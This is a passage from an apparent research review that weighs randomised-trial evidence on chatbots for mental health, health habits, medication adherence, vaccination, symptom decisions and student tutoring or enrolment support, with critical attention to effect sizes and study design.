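However, task-oriented chatbots include programs that explain an operation or help students practise English, which differ from therapy chatbots in purpose as well as warmth. The trials also differed in their participants, length and outcomes. The gap of 0.76 has a margin of error of about 0.7 either way. None of the mental health trials described here isolated the effect of warmth the way Bickmore and colleagues did when they compared warm and businesslike versions of their exercise adviser, Laura.

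The warmth may not have to come from a human. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a study in which people taking an online CBT programme for social anxiety received feedback from either a therapist or an AI. People expected to improve more with the therapist, but their anxiety fell almost as much with the AI. This suggests that an AI can take over some of a therapist's supporting role when people already have a structured course to follow. However, the course itself may have caused most of the improvement, in which case the source and tone of the feedback would matter little.

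Several research groups have asked users to rate their working alliance with a chatbot. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that Therabot's users gave it an average of about 3.6 out of 5, though most of the trials in that review did not measure alliance. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) found almost the same average among 1,205 users within five days of their installing Wysa. Ratings given that early can't just reflect gratitude for a recovery, and may reflect what users hoped for more than anything the chatbot had done for them. In a 2022 trial, *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms*, users of the chatbot XiaoE reported a stronger alliance than readers of an e-book, but a book is a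 weak comparison on a measure of alliance.

In the Kai trial, alliance did go with improvement. Students who rated Kai as warmer, more empathic and more professional used it more, and those who used it more improved more. ReachMD gives the strength of each link in standard deviations, and multiplying them gives the strength of the whole chain:

0.31 × 0.58 ≈ 0.18

So a student whose alliance rating was one standard deviation above average would be expected to use the chatbot more and, as a result, to improve by about a fifth of a standard deviation more than a student with an average rating.

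This doesn't show that a stronger bond makes people feel better, because the researchers assigned students to Kai at random but could not assign how strongly they bonded with it. For example, half the users might be hopeful and half discouraged. The hopeful users rate their bond at 4 out of 5 and improve by four points, as they would have with any chatbot or none. The discouraged users rate it at 3 and improve by one point. People with stronger bonds then improve more, even though the bond has contributed nothing. People may also improve first and then form a stronger bond.

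The link between use and improvement has the same weakness. Zenny's more active users gained slightly more well-being. But *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which people who used a chatbot more were more anxious. Anxious people may have had more questions, or the answers may have given them more to worry about.

*Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*, by Zijtregtop, summarises an experiment in Mexico that tested the effect of further use more directly. The economists Manuela Angelucci, Raissa Fabregas and Antonia Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress and offered half of them an app called Mindsurf. Over six months, access improved mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations, and moderate or severe depression was 12.6 percentage points less common than in the control group. Extending access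 beyond the third month led women to use the app more but brought no further benefit.

### Feeling better and acting differently

Nearly all of these results come from questionnaires about how people have felt recently, not whether they used the techniques the chatbot taught. A student might score better after two weeks of kind replies without ever questioning a gloomy thought on their own, while another might practise doing so every day and feel no better. A few trials also recorded changes in behaviour, such as sleeping more or seeing a therapist.

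The Mexican trial provides the best evidence of such changes. Access to Mindsurf raised the share of women who used psychotherapy by 5 percentage points, mainly among those who had been more distressed at the start. The app therefore seems to have led some people towards professional care, although critics of self-help chatbots have worried that they would draw people away from it. Women with access also slept more, went out more often and missed fewer days of work. These effects cannot all be attributed to the chatbot, because Mindsurf also contains a mood diary, audio exercises and self-assessments, and nobody tested these features separately.

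The American trial Yesil describes found no such changes. Its 400 participants, all from racial or ethnic minorities, were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half had access to a generative chatbot for maternal health, and the others received a children's book every month. A year later, the groups did not differ detectably in depression, anxiety, sleep, use of effective contraception, emergency visits or attendance at check-ups after birth. The chatbot was for maternal health in general, so the result is only weak evidence about CBT programs, but it does show that access to a knowledgeable chatbot may not be enough to improve mood or the use of health care.

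Coping skills are harder to study, because people mostly use them in private. Students with Flourish reported completing about 3.4 activities a week in the app. Cachia and colleagues suspect that activities involving other people, such as expressing gratitude, helped strengthen the sense of belonging, but they did not measure whether these students contacted others more than the waiting-list group did. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, measured engagement with CBT itself, which is closer to behaviour than a mood score. Even so, people who do an exercise when an app presents it may not remember to do it after a bad day.

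A stronger test would be whether the student who failed an exam could question the next catastrophic thought without opening the app. In the Mexican study, the share of women actively using Mindsurf fell from 82% in the first week to 22% after three months, yet the benefits persisted. The women may have learned to use the skills without the app. But some had also started psychotherapy, and many were sleeping better, either of which could have kept their mood up without any CBT exercises.

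## Do health chatbots change habits, treatment and medical decisions?

Exercising, eating well and taking tablets are harder to influence than signing a petition, because people have to keep doing them for months before they benefit. But researchers can often check these habits without relying on what people say. Phones count steps, breath tests reveal recent smoking, and pharmacy records show whether patients have collected their prescriptions. In trials that used such measures, chatbots have mostly had modest effects. The largest reported effects come from trials that relied on questionnaires or gave patients extra help from clinic staff.

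### A small average effect on habits

Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, pooled nine measures of health behaviour from six randomised trials with adolescents and young adults. The chatbots improved behaviour by a standardised mean difference of 0.11, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.19.

If weekly walking in a group has a standard deviation of 50 minutes, an SMD of 0.11 is about 5.5 extra minutes a week, with an interval of 1.5 to 9.5 minutes. If 20% of people without a chatbot met an exercise target, an effect of this size would mean that about 23% of those with a chatbot met it. A health service might still find this worthwhile if the chatbot is cheap to run, but most users would not notice the difference.

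The average combines results for different behaviours, including quitting smoking, sleep habits, mindfulness and coping with pain. Few of the trials covered exercise or diet, so the average provides little evidence about either. Most of the measures were self-reported, and the effect was smaller when the comparison group got another activity. Feng and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low.

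A broader review gives a more favourable impression. Fu, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, found 33 studies that measured health behaviour or something close to it. Of the 120 comparisons in these studies, 98 (82%) favoured the chatbot, but only 43 (36%) showed a moderate or larger effect.

The 82% is less impressive than it sounds because it includes improvements too small to distinguish from chance. If chatbots had no effect, about half of all fair comparisons would still favour them. Many comparisons were also not fair tests, because fewer than half of the 33 studies were randomised and some only compared people with their own earlier behaviour. In one study without a control group, participants' adherence to a diet improved by two standard deviations, but they had joined a programme to change their diet and might have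 improved a good deal without the chatbot. Only five of the 33 studies checked whether improvements lasted after the programme ended.

### Exercise

Researchers have studied exercise more than any other habit. In the two trials described earlier, a better relationship with a chatbot did not lead to more exercise. Users recorded their own exercise in the trial of Laura, Bickmore and colleagues' adviser, while phones counted users' steps in the trial of Alex.

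Laura's trial was an early test of social behaviour alone, but it was far too small to rule out a benefit. The number of people a trial needs in each group depends on the size of the effect it is looking for. To have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.11 at the usual level of statistical significance, it needs roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.11² ≈ 1,300 people per group

Laura's trial had about 30 people in each group. If the effect of warmth on exercise is as small as the overall effect of chatbots on young people's health behaviour, a trial of that size could not have detected it.

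Rewards may be a more promising feature than warmth. In a trial described by Fu and colleagues, a chatbot that used cues and rewards to build an exercise habit increased activity more than a version without some of the rewards. The reported statistics imply a standardised mean difference of about 0.4, but the result only just reached statistical significance.

### Diet

Evidence on diet is thinner, and almost all of it is self-reported. *Interactive Conversational Agents to Improve Dietary Behaviors for Health Promotion* (Amil, Gagnon and colleagues, 2025) found only ten studies. Two reported that people ate more fruit and vegetables, while results for protein, whole grains, sugar and salt were mixed or showed no clear change. Weight, which a better diet is meant to improve, barely changed in most of the studies that Fu and colleagues reviewed.

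Many developers hope that language models will do better than the scripted programs used in most of these studies. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested this for seven weeks with 81 people who recorded their meals in a calorie-counting app. Each had a chatbot that read their food diary and reported, for example, how their calories compared with their goals. For 26 people, the chatbot used fixed templates. For 27, a language model (Llama 3 8B) reworded the messages to make them more varied. The other 28 received the reworded messages and could also describe a difficulty, such as eating because of stress. A version of the model trained on expert-approved examples then restated the problem, offered comfort, suggested a more positive way to see it and, with the user's permission, proposed something to try.

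In a separate test before the trial, people preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time, but in the trial the new features had little or no effect on what people ate. Li and colleagues compared each pair of groups on six dietary goals. Only one of the 18 comparisons was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. In that comparison, the group with counselling moved closer to its carbohydrate goals than the group with rewording alone. The groups did not differ detectably in mood either.

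People with the counselling feature used the chatbot on more days than those with the basic version. However, the chatbot offered them counselling every Friday, which probably accounts for some of the extra use. Some participants appreciated the sympathy, but others found it got in the way of a useful answer or thought the advice was too general. The counselling also did not use the food diary, so it could not, for example, tell someone worried about snacking that they mostly snacked after skipping lunch.

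A larger model with access to the diary might have done better, and with fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the basic version helped. The trial does show that users' preference for a chatbot's wording poorly predicts whether the wording will change their diet.

### Smoking

Smoking is easier to study because the goal is clear and a breath or urine test can check what people say. Olano-Espinosa, Avila-Tomas and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Conversational Chatbot (Dejal@bot) for the Adult Population*, tested a Telegram chatbot with 513 Spanish smokers who wanted to quit. The comparison group got usual counselling from primary-care staff. After six months, 26% of the chatbot group had stopped smoking, compared with 18.8% of the comparison group, according to ElshikhIdris, Ali and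 colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care*.

One extra person quit for every 14 offered the chatbot, a difference of about seven percentage points. The result is encouraging because the comparison group received real help, whereas many chatbots have only been compared with a waiting list. But if the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is also about seven points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to 14 points.

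Fu and colleagues describe the outcome as biochemically validated, which means that a test confirmed it. But they also give the trial an odds ratio of 0.84. An odds ratio divides the odds of quitting with the chatbot by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 would mean that the chatbot group did worse. The published rates give a different answer:

(0.26 ÷ 0.74) ÷ (0.188 ÷ 0.812) ≈ 1.5

The review's figure therefore looks like a mistake, but Fu and colleagues use it as evidence that shorter programmes help smokers less than longer ones.

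People who used the Telegram chatbot more than four times, for over half an hour in total, were more likely to quit than those who used it less. But the same was true of people in the counselling group who had that much contact with staff, which suggests that determined smokers make more use of whatever help they are offered.

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes* describes a trial that checked abstinence with breath and urine tests. Abstinence was 2.15 times as high in the chatbot group as in the control group. However, the chatbot was part of a larger digital programme that patients used alongside their treatment, so it may not explain the whole difference. The programme also aimed to increase exercise, but the two groups were equally active.

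In another study in the same review, 64% of participants had not smoked after 24 weeks, compared with 26% in the Spanish trial. But these participants were also seeing doctors about their smoking, and the researchers compared them with figures from a national survey instead of a randomised control group. Differences in who took part and what other treatment they had probably explain more of the gap than the quality of the chatbots.

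### Taking medication

Many people with long-term illnesses miss doses or stop taking their tablets, sometimes because they forget. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence*, pooled six randomised trials that compared chatbots with usual care. Chatbots improved adherence by an SMD of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.17 to 1.22). That would make medication one of the areas where chatbots help most, but the result depended heavily on how researchers measured adherence. The SMD was 1.14 in trials that relied on patients' own reports, 1.05 in trials that counted leftover pills, and 0.13 in trials that used pharmacies' refill records. The confidence interval for the refill trials ran from −0.10 to 0.37, so their results are compatible with no benefit.

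| Patients | What the chatbot group got | Measure | Chatbot group | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,640 Americans with heart or circulatory conditions | Messages when a refill was at least a week late | Refill records | Medication for 63.0% of days | 60.6% of days |
| 182 Americans prescribed statins | Weekly to monthly messages, timed around refills | Refill records | Medication for 74.2% of days | 63.9% of days |
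| 439 Pakistanis with high blood pressure | Daily reminders, answers to questions, a doctor on call | Pill counts (and a questionnaire) | 83 of 220 people took enough | 2 of 219 people |
| 28 Americans who had had a stroke | Daily reminders, visual checks that they took each pill, alerts to clinic staff | Pill counts (and blood tests) | 97.2% of doses | 90.6% of doses |
| 262 Indians having chemotherapy | Reminders and education | Questionnaire | 71.8% had moderate or high adherence | 27.5% |
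| 85 Spaniards with type 2 diabetes | Weekly support and answers to questions | Questionnaire | Adherence rose from 58.6% to 72.4% | Fell from 60% to 52% |

Patients may exaggerate on a questionnaire, or throw pills away before a count. Refill records are harder to influence, but they show only that somebody collected the tablets. The trials differed in more than how they measured adherence, so their results don't establish that the chatbots mostly changed what patients said. In the two trials that counted pills, the chatbot also sent daily reminders, and clinic staff could step in when something went wrong. In the Pakistani trial, blood pressure fell by about 7 mmHg more in the chatbot group, which suggests that patients really were taking more of their medication, but doesn't show whether this was because of the chatbot or the doctor on call.

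Chen and colleagues conclude that regular contact works better than occasional messages. But no trial randomised how often the chatbot sent messages, and the evidence for daily contact comes from those same two trials, so the effect of message frequency can't be separated from the effects of staff involvement and pill counts. Chen and colleagues also recommend chatbots that combine three functions, such as reminders, education and answering questions, over those with two. The evidence for this is weak, because the average effects for the combinations they pooled were almost identical, at 0.76 and 0.77.

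The largest trial included more than four-fifths of all the patients and had an SMD of only 0.05. It has limited influence on the overall average because Chen and colleagues' method weights large and small trials more equally when their results differ widely.

### A randomised test of proactive messages

Feng and colleagues found that chatbots that sent reminders changed young people's behaviour more than chatbots that did not. But they compared different trials, which may have differed in many other ways. The largest medication trial is better evidence about the effect of unprompted messages, because it assigned them at random.

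All the patients in the trial had already been late refilling a prescription. Each time a refill was at least seven days overdue, software sent them up to five messages. Over a year, after adjustment for other differences, patients who got messages and a chatbot had medication available 2.3 percentage points more of the time than patients with usual care, or about eight extra days. The confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 4.2 points, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

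An overdue refill is a good sign that a patient needs help, but it doesn't show why they stopped or whether they want to be contacted about it. A message may be enough for a patient who forgot, but it will probably do little for one who stopped because of side effects unless the conversation leads to a change of prescription. The chatbot itself seems to have added little. Patients in the chatbot group had medication for 63.0% of days, compared with about 62% in the trial's two groups that got text messages without a chatbot and 60.6% with usual care.

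### Vaccination

Unlike taking tablets, getting vaccinated requires only one or a few visits, so a chatbot may only need to influence people briefly. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model chatbot on parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in China. HPV, the human papillomavirus, causes almost all cervical cancer. The vaccine prevents infection, but most Chinese families must pay for it, and even the cheaper, locally made vaccines cost about $48 a dose.

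The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to either the chatbot or the usual local promotion of the vaccine. Their analysis included 2,671 parents. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked a vaccination for their daughter or had her vaccinated, compared with 1.8% of the others, a difference of one extra booking or vaccination for every 19 parents.

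Most of these were bookings. In the chatbot group, 75 girls had appointments and 17 had been vaccinated, compared with 24 and one in the other group. The figures seem to come from parents' answers to a follow-up survey, not from clinic records. A booking is still a stricter measure than a stated intention, but some families will have cancelled or forgotten.

The chatbot had no detectable effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate. About seven in ten parents were willing at the start, but few had acted on it. At the end, 70.9% of the chatbot group and 68.1% of the others were willing, both slightly lower than at the start. As in the petition experiments, the chatbot seems to have got more people to act without persuading many who were opposed.

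The chatbot may have helped by answering practical questions and sending parents to a professional. Users typically spent about three minutes per session and asked 12 questions in total. Parents asked most often about vaccine safety and side effects, but also about age limits, prices and how to book. In the chatbot group, 49.1% of parents discussed the vaccine with a health professional during the two weeks, compared with 17.6% of the others. Their scores on a ten-point knowledge test also improved by 0.7 points more than those of the other parents.

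The trial does not show that the conversation itself was necessary, because parents in the comparison group got no extra attention. A phone call from a nurse, or a page with the same information and a booking link, might have worked as well.

### Deciding what to do about symptoms

Someone with a new symptom first has to work out what might be wrong and how urgent it is, whereas the parents in China only had to decide whether to follow an official recommendation. The University of Oxford describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people were given scenarios written by doctors and had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do, such as see a GP or go to a hospital's emergency department. In one scenario, a young man developed a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother was constantly exhausted and out of breath. Some participants used a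 language model, while others used ordinary sources such as a web search or their own judgement.

Participants who used a language model did not make better decisions than other participants, even though these models do very well in tests of medical knowledge. The problem was partly in how participants and models communicated. Participants often did not know which details to give, small changes in the wording of a question led to very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad advice, which participants struggled to tell apart.

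If the young man types only that his head hurts after drinking, the chatbot might reasonably suggest water and rest. If he adds that the pain came on within seconds and is the worst of his life, it should tell him to go to hospital. A doctor would ask how quickly the pain started and how bad it is, but a patient may not know that these details matter. Asking better questions might therefore do more to improve people's decisions than giving the chatbot more medical knowledge.

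The participants were not ill, so the trial measured their judgement rather than what they would do in an emergency. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully, or leave out something embarrassing. Poor advice could still do harm, because most people in the personal-advice trial said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

### The effect of an AI label

People are less willing to follow medical advice if they believe it comes from an AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed participants short exchanges about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia. Everyone read the same advice, but the researchers attributed it to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or an AI whose answers a doctor had checked and revised.

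In the second of two experiments, 1,230 people from the UK were less willing to follow advice labelled as coming from an AI, or from an AI supervised by a doctor, than advice labelled as coming from a doctor. The difference was at least 0.31 standard deviations for both AI labels. Readers rated the supervised AI's advice no more reliable or empathetic than that of the AI alone, so a doctor's involvement did not seem to reassure them.

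The result was different for the only behaviour the experiment measured. Participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the advice, and about as many did so when it was an AI (18.5%) as when it was a doctor (19.3%). Saving a link requires no commitment, but it suggests that people may be curious about an AI adviser even if they are reluctant to say they would follow its advice.

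The medical experiments seem to conflict with the debates described earlier, in which people argued less with a partner they believed was an AI and were persuaded more. But the alternative in the debates was an ordinary person with an opinion, while in the medical experiments it was a doctor. An AI label may lower people's resistance to an argument and still count against advice on a subject where they expect professional training.

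*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found a smaller effect among 1,502 American adults. Participants read advice about cholesterol and chest pain and rated from 1 to 4 whether the patient should take it. The average was 3.36 when the advice came from a human nurse, 3.20 when it came from a specialised "AI nurse" and 3.22 when it came from ChatGPT. All three averages were above 3, so most participants thought the patient should probably follow the advice, whatever its source. Describing the AI as trained for medicine made no detectable difference.

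The scores depended more on whether the advice matched common sense than on who gave it. Intuitive advice scored 3.40 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, a gap almost twice as large as the one between the human nurse and either AI. For chest pain, the gap was wider, at 0.41 points, even though the counterintuitive advice was correct in treating the pain as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

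## What have tutoring and student-support chatbots changed?

Universities and schools use some chatbots to support students and others to teach them. A support chatbot reminds students to enrol, pay their fees and hand in work, and succeeds if more of them do. A tutoring chatbot succeeds only if students know or can do more once they stop using it. Either kind may also change how students study, for example whether they practise, ask for help or explain their reasoning. A chatbot can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others. For example, a reminder may get an essay in on time without improving it, and a chatbot that gives out answers can help a student complete a worksheet without learning anything.

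In trials, chatbot reminders have raised the share of students who complete administrative tasks by a few percentage points and slightly improved some grades. The effects of tutoring chatbots have ranged from large gains to losses.

### Getting students to enrol

Between 10% and 20% of Americans who finish high school intending to go to college do not start that autumn. Over the summer they have to apply for financial aid, send in their school records and prove they have been vaccinated, and some give up or miss a deadline. Georgia State University, a large public university in Atlanta, was losing up to 18% of the students who had said they would enrol.

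In 2016 Georgia State University began texting new students through a chatbot called Pounce. The software checked the university's records so that, for instance, only students who had not sent in a vaccination form got a message about it. Students could text back with questions, which Pounce answered from a bank of prepared replies or passed on to staff if it found no match.

*Conditions under which college students can be responsive to text-based nudging* (Page, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 7,489 admitted students to Pounce or to the usual enrolment process. Among the quarter or so who had already committed to Georgia State, the chatbot raised on-time enrolment by 3.3 percentage points, from 84.6% in the control group. The confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.2 to 6.4 points. Pounce had no detectable effect on the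 other students, many of whom probably planned to go elsewhere. As with the petitions, the messages seem to have helped people do what they already meant to do.

According to the university's records, committed students with Pounce were about 4 percentage points more likely than the control group to send in their final school transcript, 6 points more likely to complete the counselling required for a student loan, and 5 points less likely to have their registration blocked over vaccinations. They were no more likely to pay a housing deposit or to apply for federal aid, which nearly all of the control group had done anyway.

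Some of the extra students would otherwise have gone to another college. Enrolment at two-year colleges fell by 1.3 percentage points, and enrolment at any college or university rose by 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The trial therefore shows that Pounce helped students carry out their plan to attend Georgia State, but not that it brought more people into higher education.

Conversation was a small part of what students received. The average committed student got about 67 messages, of which only three were automatic answers to questions. Earlier programmes in which human advisers sent reminders and answered replies had similar effects on enrolment. The software's main advantage was that it saved work. One adviser could look after about 200 students by text, whereas Pounce passed on to staff only about one message for every five students.

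### Keeping students enrolled

Page and colleagues then tested the chatbot in two trials with students who had already started college. One trial covered 13,656 students on the four-year Atlanta campus in 2018–19, and the other covered 11,561 students on the university's two-year campuses in 2020–21. The table shows the control group's rate, followed by the change with the chatbot.

| What students did | Four-year campus | Two-year campuses |
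|---|---|---|
| Applied for federal aid | 59%; about 3 points more | 47%; about 1.5 points more |
| Registered for the next year's courses | About 67%; 2.8 points more | 28%; about 2 points more |
| Paid an overdue balance early in the autumn | 22%; 7 to 9 points more | Not reported in the same way |
| Completed a required check of their aid application | Similar change, but not statistically significant | 22%; about 8 points more |
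| Earned credits and better grades | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The larger effects were found in small groups, because the chatbot messaged students about a problem only if they had it. For example, only 374 students on the Atlanta campus had an overdue balance that autumn.

The chatbot prompted some students only to act sooner. On the Atlanta campus, it had raised course registration by 4.7 percentage points in mid-April but by 2.8 in late June, so about two-fifths of the early lead came from students who would have registered later anyway. Acting sooner can still be useful, since popular classes fill up and students with unpaid bills can lose their places.

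Messages that encouraged students to see an adviser or attend tutoring sessions had little or no effect. Page and colleagues suggest that reminders work best when a task is urgent or has serious consequences, and when the message goes only to people who still have to do it. A student can pay a bill in one sitting and may lose their place if they don't, whereas tutoring takes an hour every week and has no penalty for staying away. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers randomised who got messages, not which tasks the messages were about.

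### Reminders within a course

A course is a harder test for reminders than a form because students have work to do all semester. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues (2026) report trials of the same technology in two large online courses at Georgia State, with 1,568 students in American government and 915 in microeconomics. Half of the students got two or three texts a week about deadlines, missing work and available help. They could also text questions at any time, and a teaching assistant handled those the software could not answer.

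Students in the control group already got email reminders from their instructors and texts from the university's general chatbot, so the trials measured only the added benefit of a course-specific chatbot.

With the course chatbot, the share of students who earned an A or a B rose by 4 percentage points, from 61%. The researchers had not named this as a main outcome when they registered the trials. Their main measures of performance were the final numeric grade and whether students passed, and neither changed detectably in the two courses combined. The increase in As and Bs remained statistically significant after correcting for testing several grade outcomes, so it is not easy to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than a planned result would have been.

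In microeconomics, women with the chatbot earned final grades 7 points higher (out of 100) than women without it, while men's grades did not change. The government course had no comparable difference between men and women. Meyer and colleagues compared many groups of students, so this result needs repeating before other universities rely on it.

The chatbot raised attendance at the course's tutoring sessions by about 2 percentage points, from 7% in government and 2.4% in microeconomics. According to Meyer and colleagues, this accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of the improvement in grades. Microeconomics students also became about 5 percentage points more likely to complete their practice quizzes, but government students' work and exam results did not detectably change.

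It is unclear whether students learned more economics or politics. Course grades depend on participation and handing in work as well as knowledge, so a reminder can raise a grade by preventing a missed quiz. The chatbot had no detectable effect on students' grades in their other courses that semester, or on whether they took another course in the subject the next semester. Students seem to have followed specific advice without becoming better organised in general.

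None of the Georgia State trials varied the chatbot's social behaviour. Pounce had a mascot's name and a friendly tone, and the course messages offered encouragement, but no group got the same reminders without these features.

### Joining students' discussions unasked

A chatbot can also take the initiative while students are working. Researchers have tried this with pairs of students who discuss a task online. The chatbot uses techniques that teachers call academically productive talk, which are meant to get students to explain their reasoning and build on each other's ideas. For example, if two students are designing a website and one writes that short menus are better, the chatbot might break in to ask how this relates to what the course taught about memory.

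Tegos and Demetriadis (2017), in *Conversational Agents Improve Peer Learning through Building on Prior Knowledge*, tested a chatbot with 72 undergraduates working in pairs. The chatbot used the instructor's map of the course's main ideas to prompt students to connect those ideas with what they were writing. Pairs who got the prompts learned more, both individually and together, than pairs who didn't. They also explained their reasoning more often, which may be why they learned more.

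The control group got no prompts, so the benefit could have come from the questions themselves rather than from the chatbot's interruptions. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group that could ask for the same questions whenever they wanted them.

An earlier experiment came closer to isolating a social feature. In *Conversational agents for academically productive talk*, Tegos, Demetriadis and colleagues (2016) assigned 96 computer science students to work in pairs without a chatbot, with one that addressed both partners, or with one that addressed a particular student. Both versions of the chatbot improved learning and the pairs' work on the task, but the version that addressed one student improved individuals' knowledge and explicit reasoning more. This may be because a student whom the chatbot singles out feels more or less obliged to answer, while partners who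 are asked together can each leave the question to the other. That would be a social effect that doesn't depend on the chatbot's warmth.

The content of an interruption matters too. In *Design of conversational agents for CSCL* (computer-supported collaborative learning), Michos et al. (2020) compared two kinds of chatbot prompt in a university class. Students who got prompts based on subject knowledge wrote more messages with explicit reasoning and were more satisfied with the chatbot. But students in both groups complained that it interrupted at the wrong moment or missed the context of their discussion. A teacher in the room can see when two students are in the middle of an argument and wait to interrupt.

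### A tutor that responds to feelings

Teachers often say that they watch students' faces and adjust their lessons accordingly. Researchers tested whether this helps using AutoTutor, a program that teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. The ordinary version responds to what a student seems to understand. Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and colleagues built another version that also responds to boredom, confusion and frustration.

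*I Feel Your Pain*, by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, reports that the program detected these states from features of the conversation, large body movements and the face. Combining these sources makes sense because each is ambiguous alone. For example, a student who takes a long time to answer may be bored, stuck or thinking hard.

The program then chose a reply to suit the student's emotion. It told a mildly bored student that "this stuff can be kind of dull sometimes" and offered to help them get through it. When a student was confused, it attributed the confusion to the difficulty of the material and encouraged them to keep going. Its animated face and synthetic voice expressed matching emotions.

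The researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to either an emotion-sensitive tutor or an ordinary one for two half-hour sessions. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the emotion-sensitive tutor, but only in the second session. Students who already knew a good deal learned less from it in the first session. Students who used the emotion-sensitive tutor also did better on later tests that required them to apply what they had learned to new problems.

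Encouragement may help a student who has been struggling for half an hour more than one who has just begun, and sympathy may distract a student who is doing well. Working through confusion may also deepen understanding, so a tutor that reassures too quickly could hinder learning. However, these explanations came after the results, and the groups were small. If the students were split evenly by tutor and by prior knowledge, each group had about 21 students, which gives each comparison a margin of error of roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

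Unlike most trials of teaching software, this trial varied social behaviour, but it changed several things at once, including the words, the face and the voice. It also had no group that received sympathetic messages at random moments, so we can't tell whether recognising the student's emotion mattered or whether any encouragement would have had the same effect.

Another experiment did include such a group, though it varied the teaching instead of the warmth. UNC-ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor, checked students' voices and wording for signs of uncertainty. When a student gave a correct answer but seemed unsure, it added an explanation or a further question. D'Mello and colleagues describe a trial that divided 72 learners into three groups, which got this extra teaching when they seemed unsure, at random points, or not at all. The first group learned slightly more than the others, but the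 difference could easily have been due to chance. The software often misjudged how certain students were, so it missed many opportunities to help.

*Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System that Detects and Adapts to User Affective States* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) tested a system that also responded when users lost interest. The system increased task success, but only for men. In Georgia State's microeconomics course only women benefited, and with AutoTutor only beginners did. The studies tested different systems and measured different outcomes, so their results do not contradict one another, but they give little guidance about who will benefit from a new system.

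### Tutors built on language models

AutoTutor could teach only the topics its developers had prepared. A language model can help with almost any homework question, and it will usually give the answer outright unless someone tells it not to.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbot help affected nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some classes used an ordinary chat program based on GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version that had each problem's solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without help.

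During practice, pupils who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those who used the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than the control group, and the tutoring version's users did about as well as the control group. If the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 both times, the ordinary chatbot's users would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the tutoring version's users about 68 and 30.

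Many pupils had asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer. The hints prevented the harm this caused but produced no detectable gain in learning, despite the very large gain during practice. The two versions differed in their teaching method and the information they had, not in friendliness.

A trial at Harvard had a much better result. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, also published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 physics students one lesson at home with a GPT-4 tutor and another in class, where students solved problems together with help from instructors. Half the students had the tutor for the first topic and half for the second, so the researchers could compare how much each student learned with each method. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

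The tutor took students through a planned lesson one step at a time, using worked solutions that the researchers had supplied to prevent mistakes. Students worked alone, at their own speed. No group studied the same material at home without a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effects of the lesson plan and self-pacing. Students took the tests straight after the lessons, so the results don't measure what they remembered weeks later. The researchers did not vary the tutor's social behaviour.

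*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, in which secondary-school pupils attended after-school English sessions for six weeks. They practised with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations more than that of pupils who were not offered the sessions, a useful gain for such a short programme. But the control group got no extra lessons, so the chatbot's effect cannot be separated from that of the teachers and the additional hours of English. The trial also did not vary how sociable the chatbot was.

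These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used chatbots differently. The Turkish pupils used the chatbot for exercises after a teacher had explained the topic, and their control group did the same exercises. At Harvard the chatbot delivered the lesson itself, and in Nigeria it came with extra teaching. The Turkish trial provides the clearest evidence about teaching method because it compared two chatbots in the same setting. The chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm done by the one that gave answers.

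All three trials used models from 2023 or 2024. Today's models are far better at mathematics, so pupils should learn fewer mistakes from them. But better models will not stop pupils from copying answers, and could make copying more tempting because the answers are now nearly always right.

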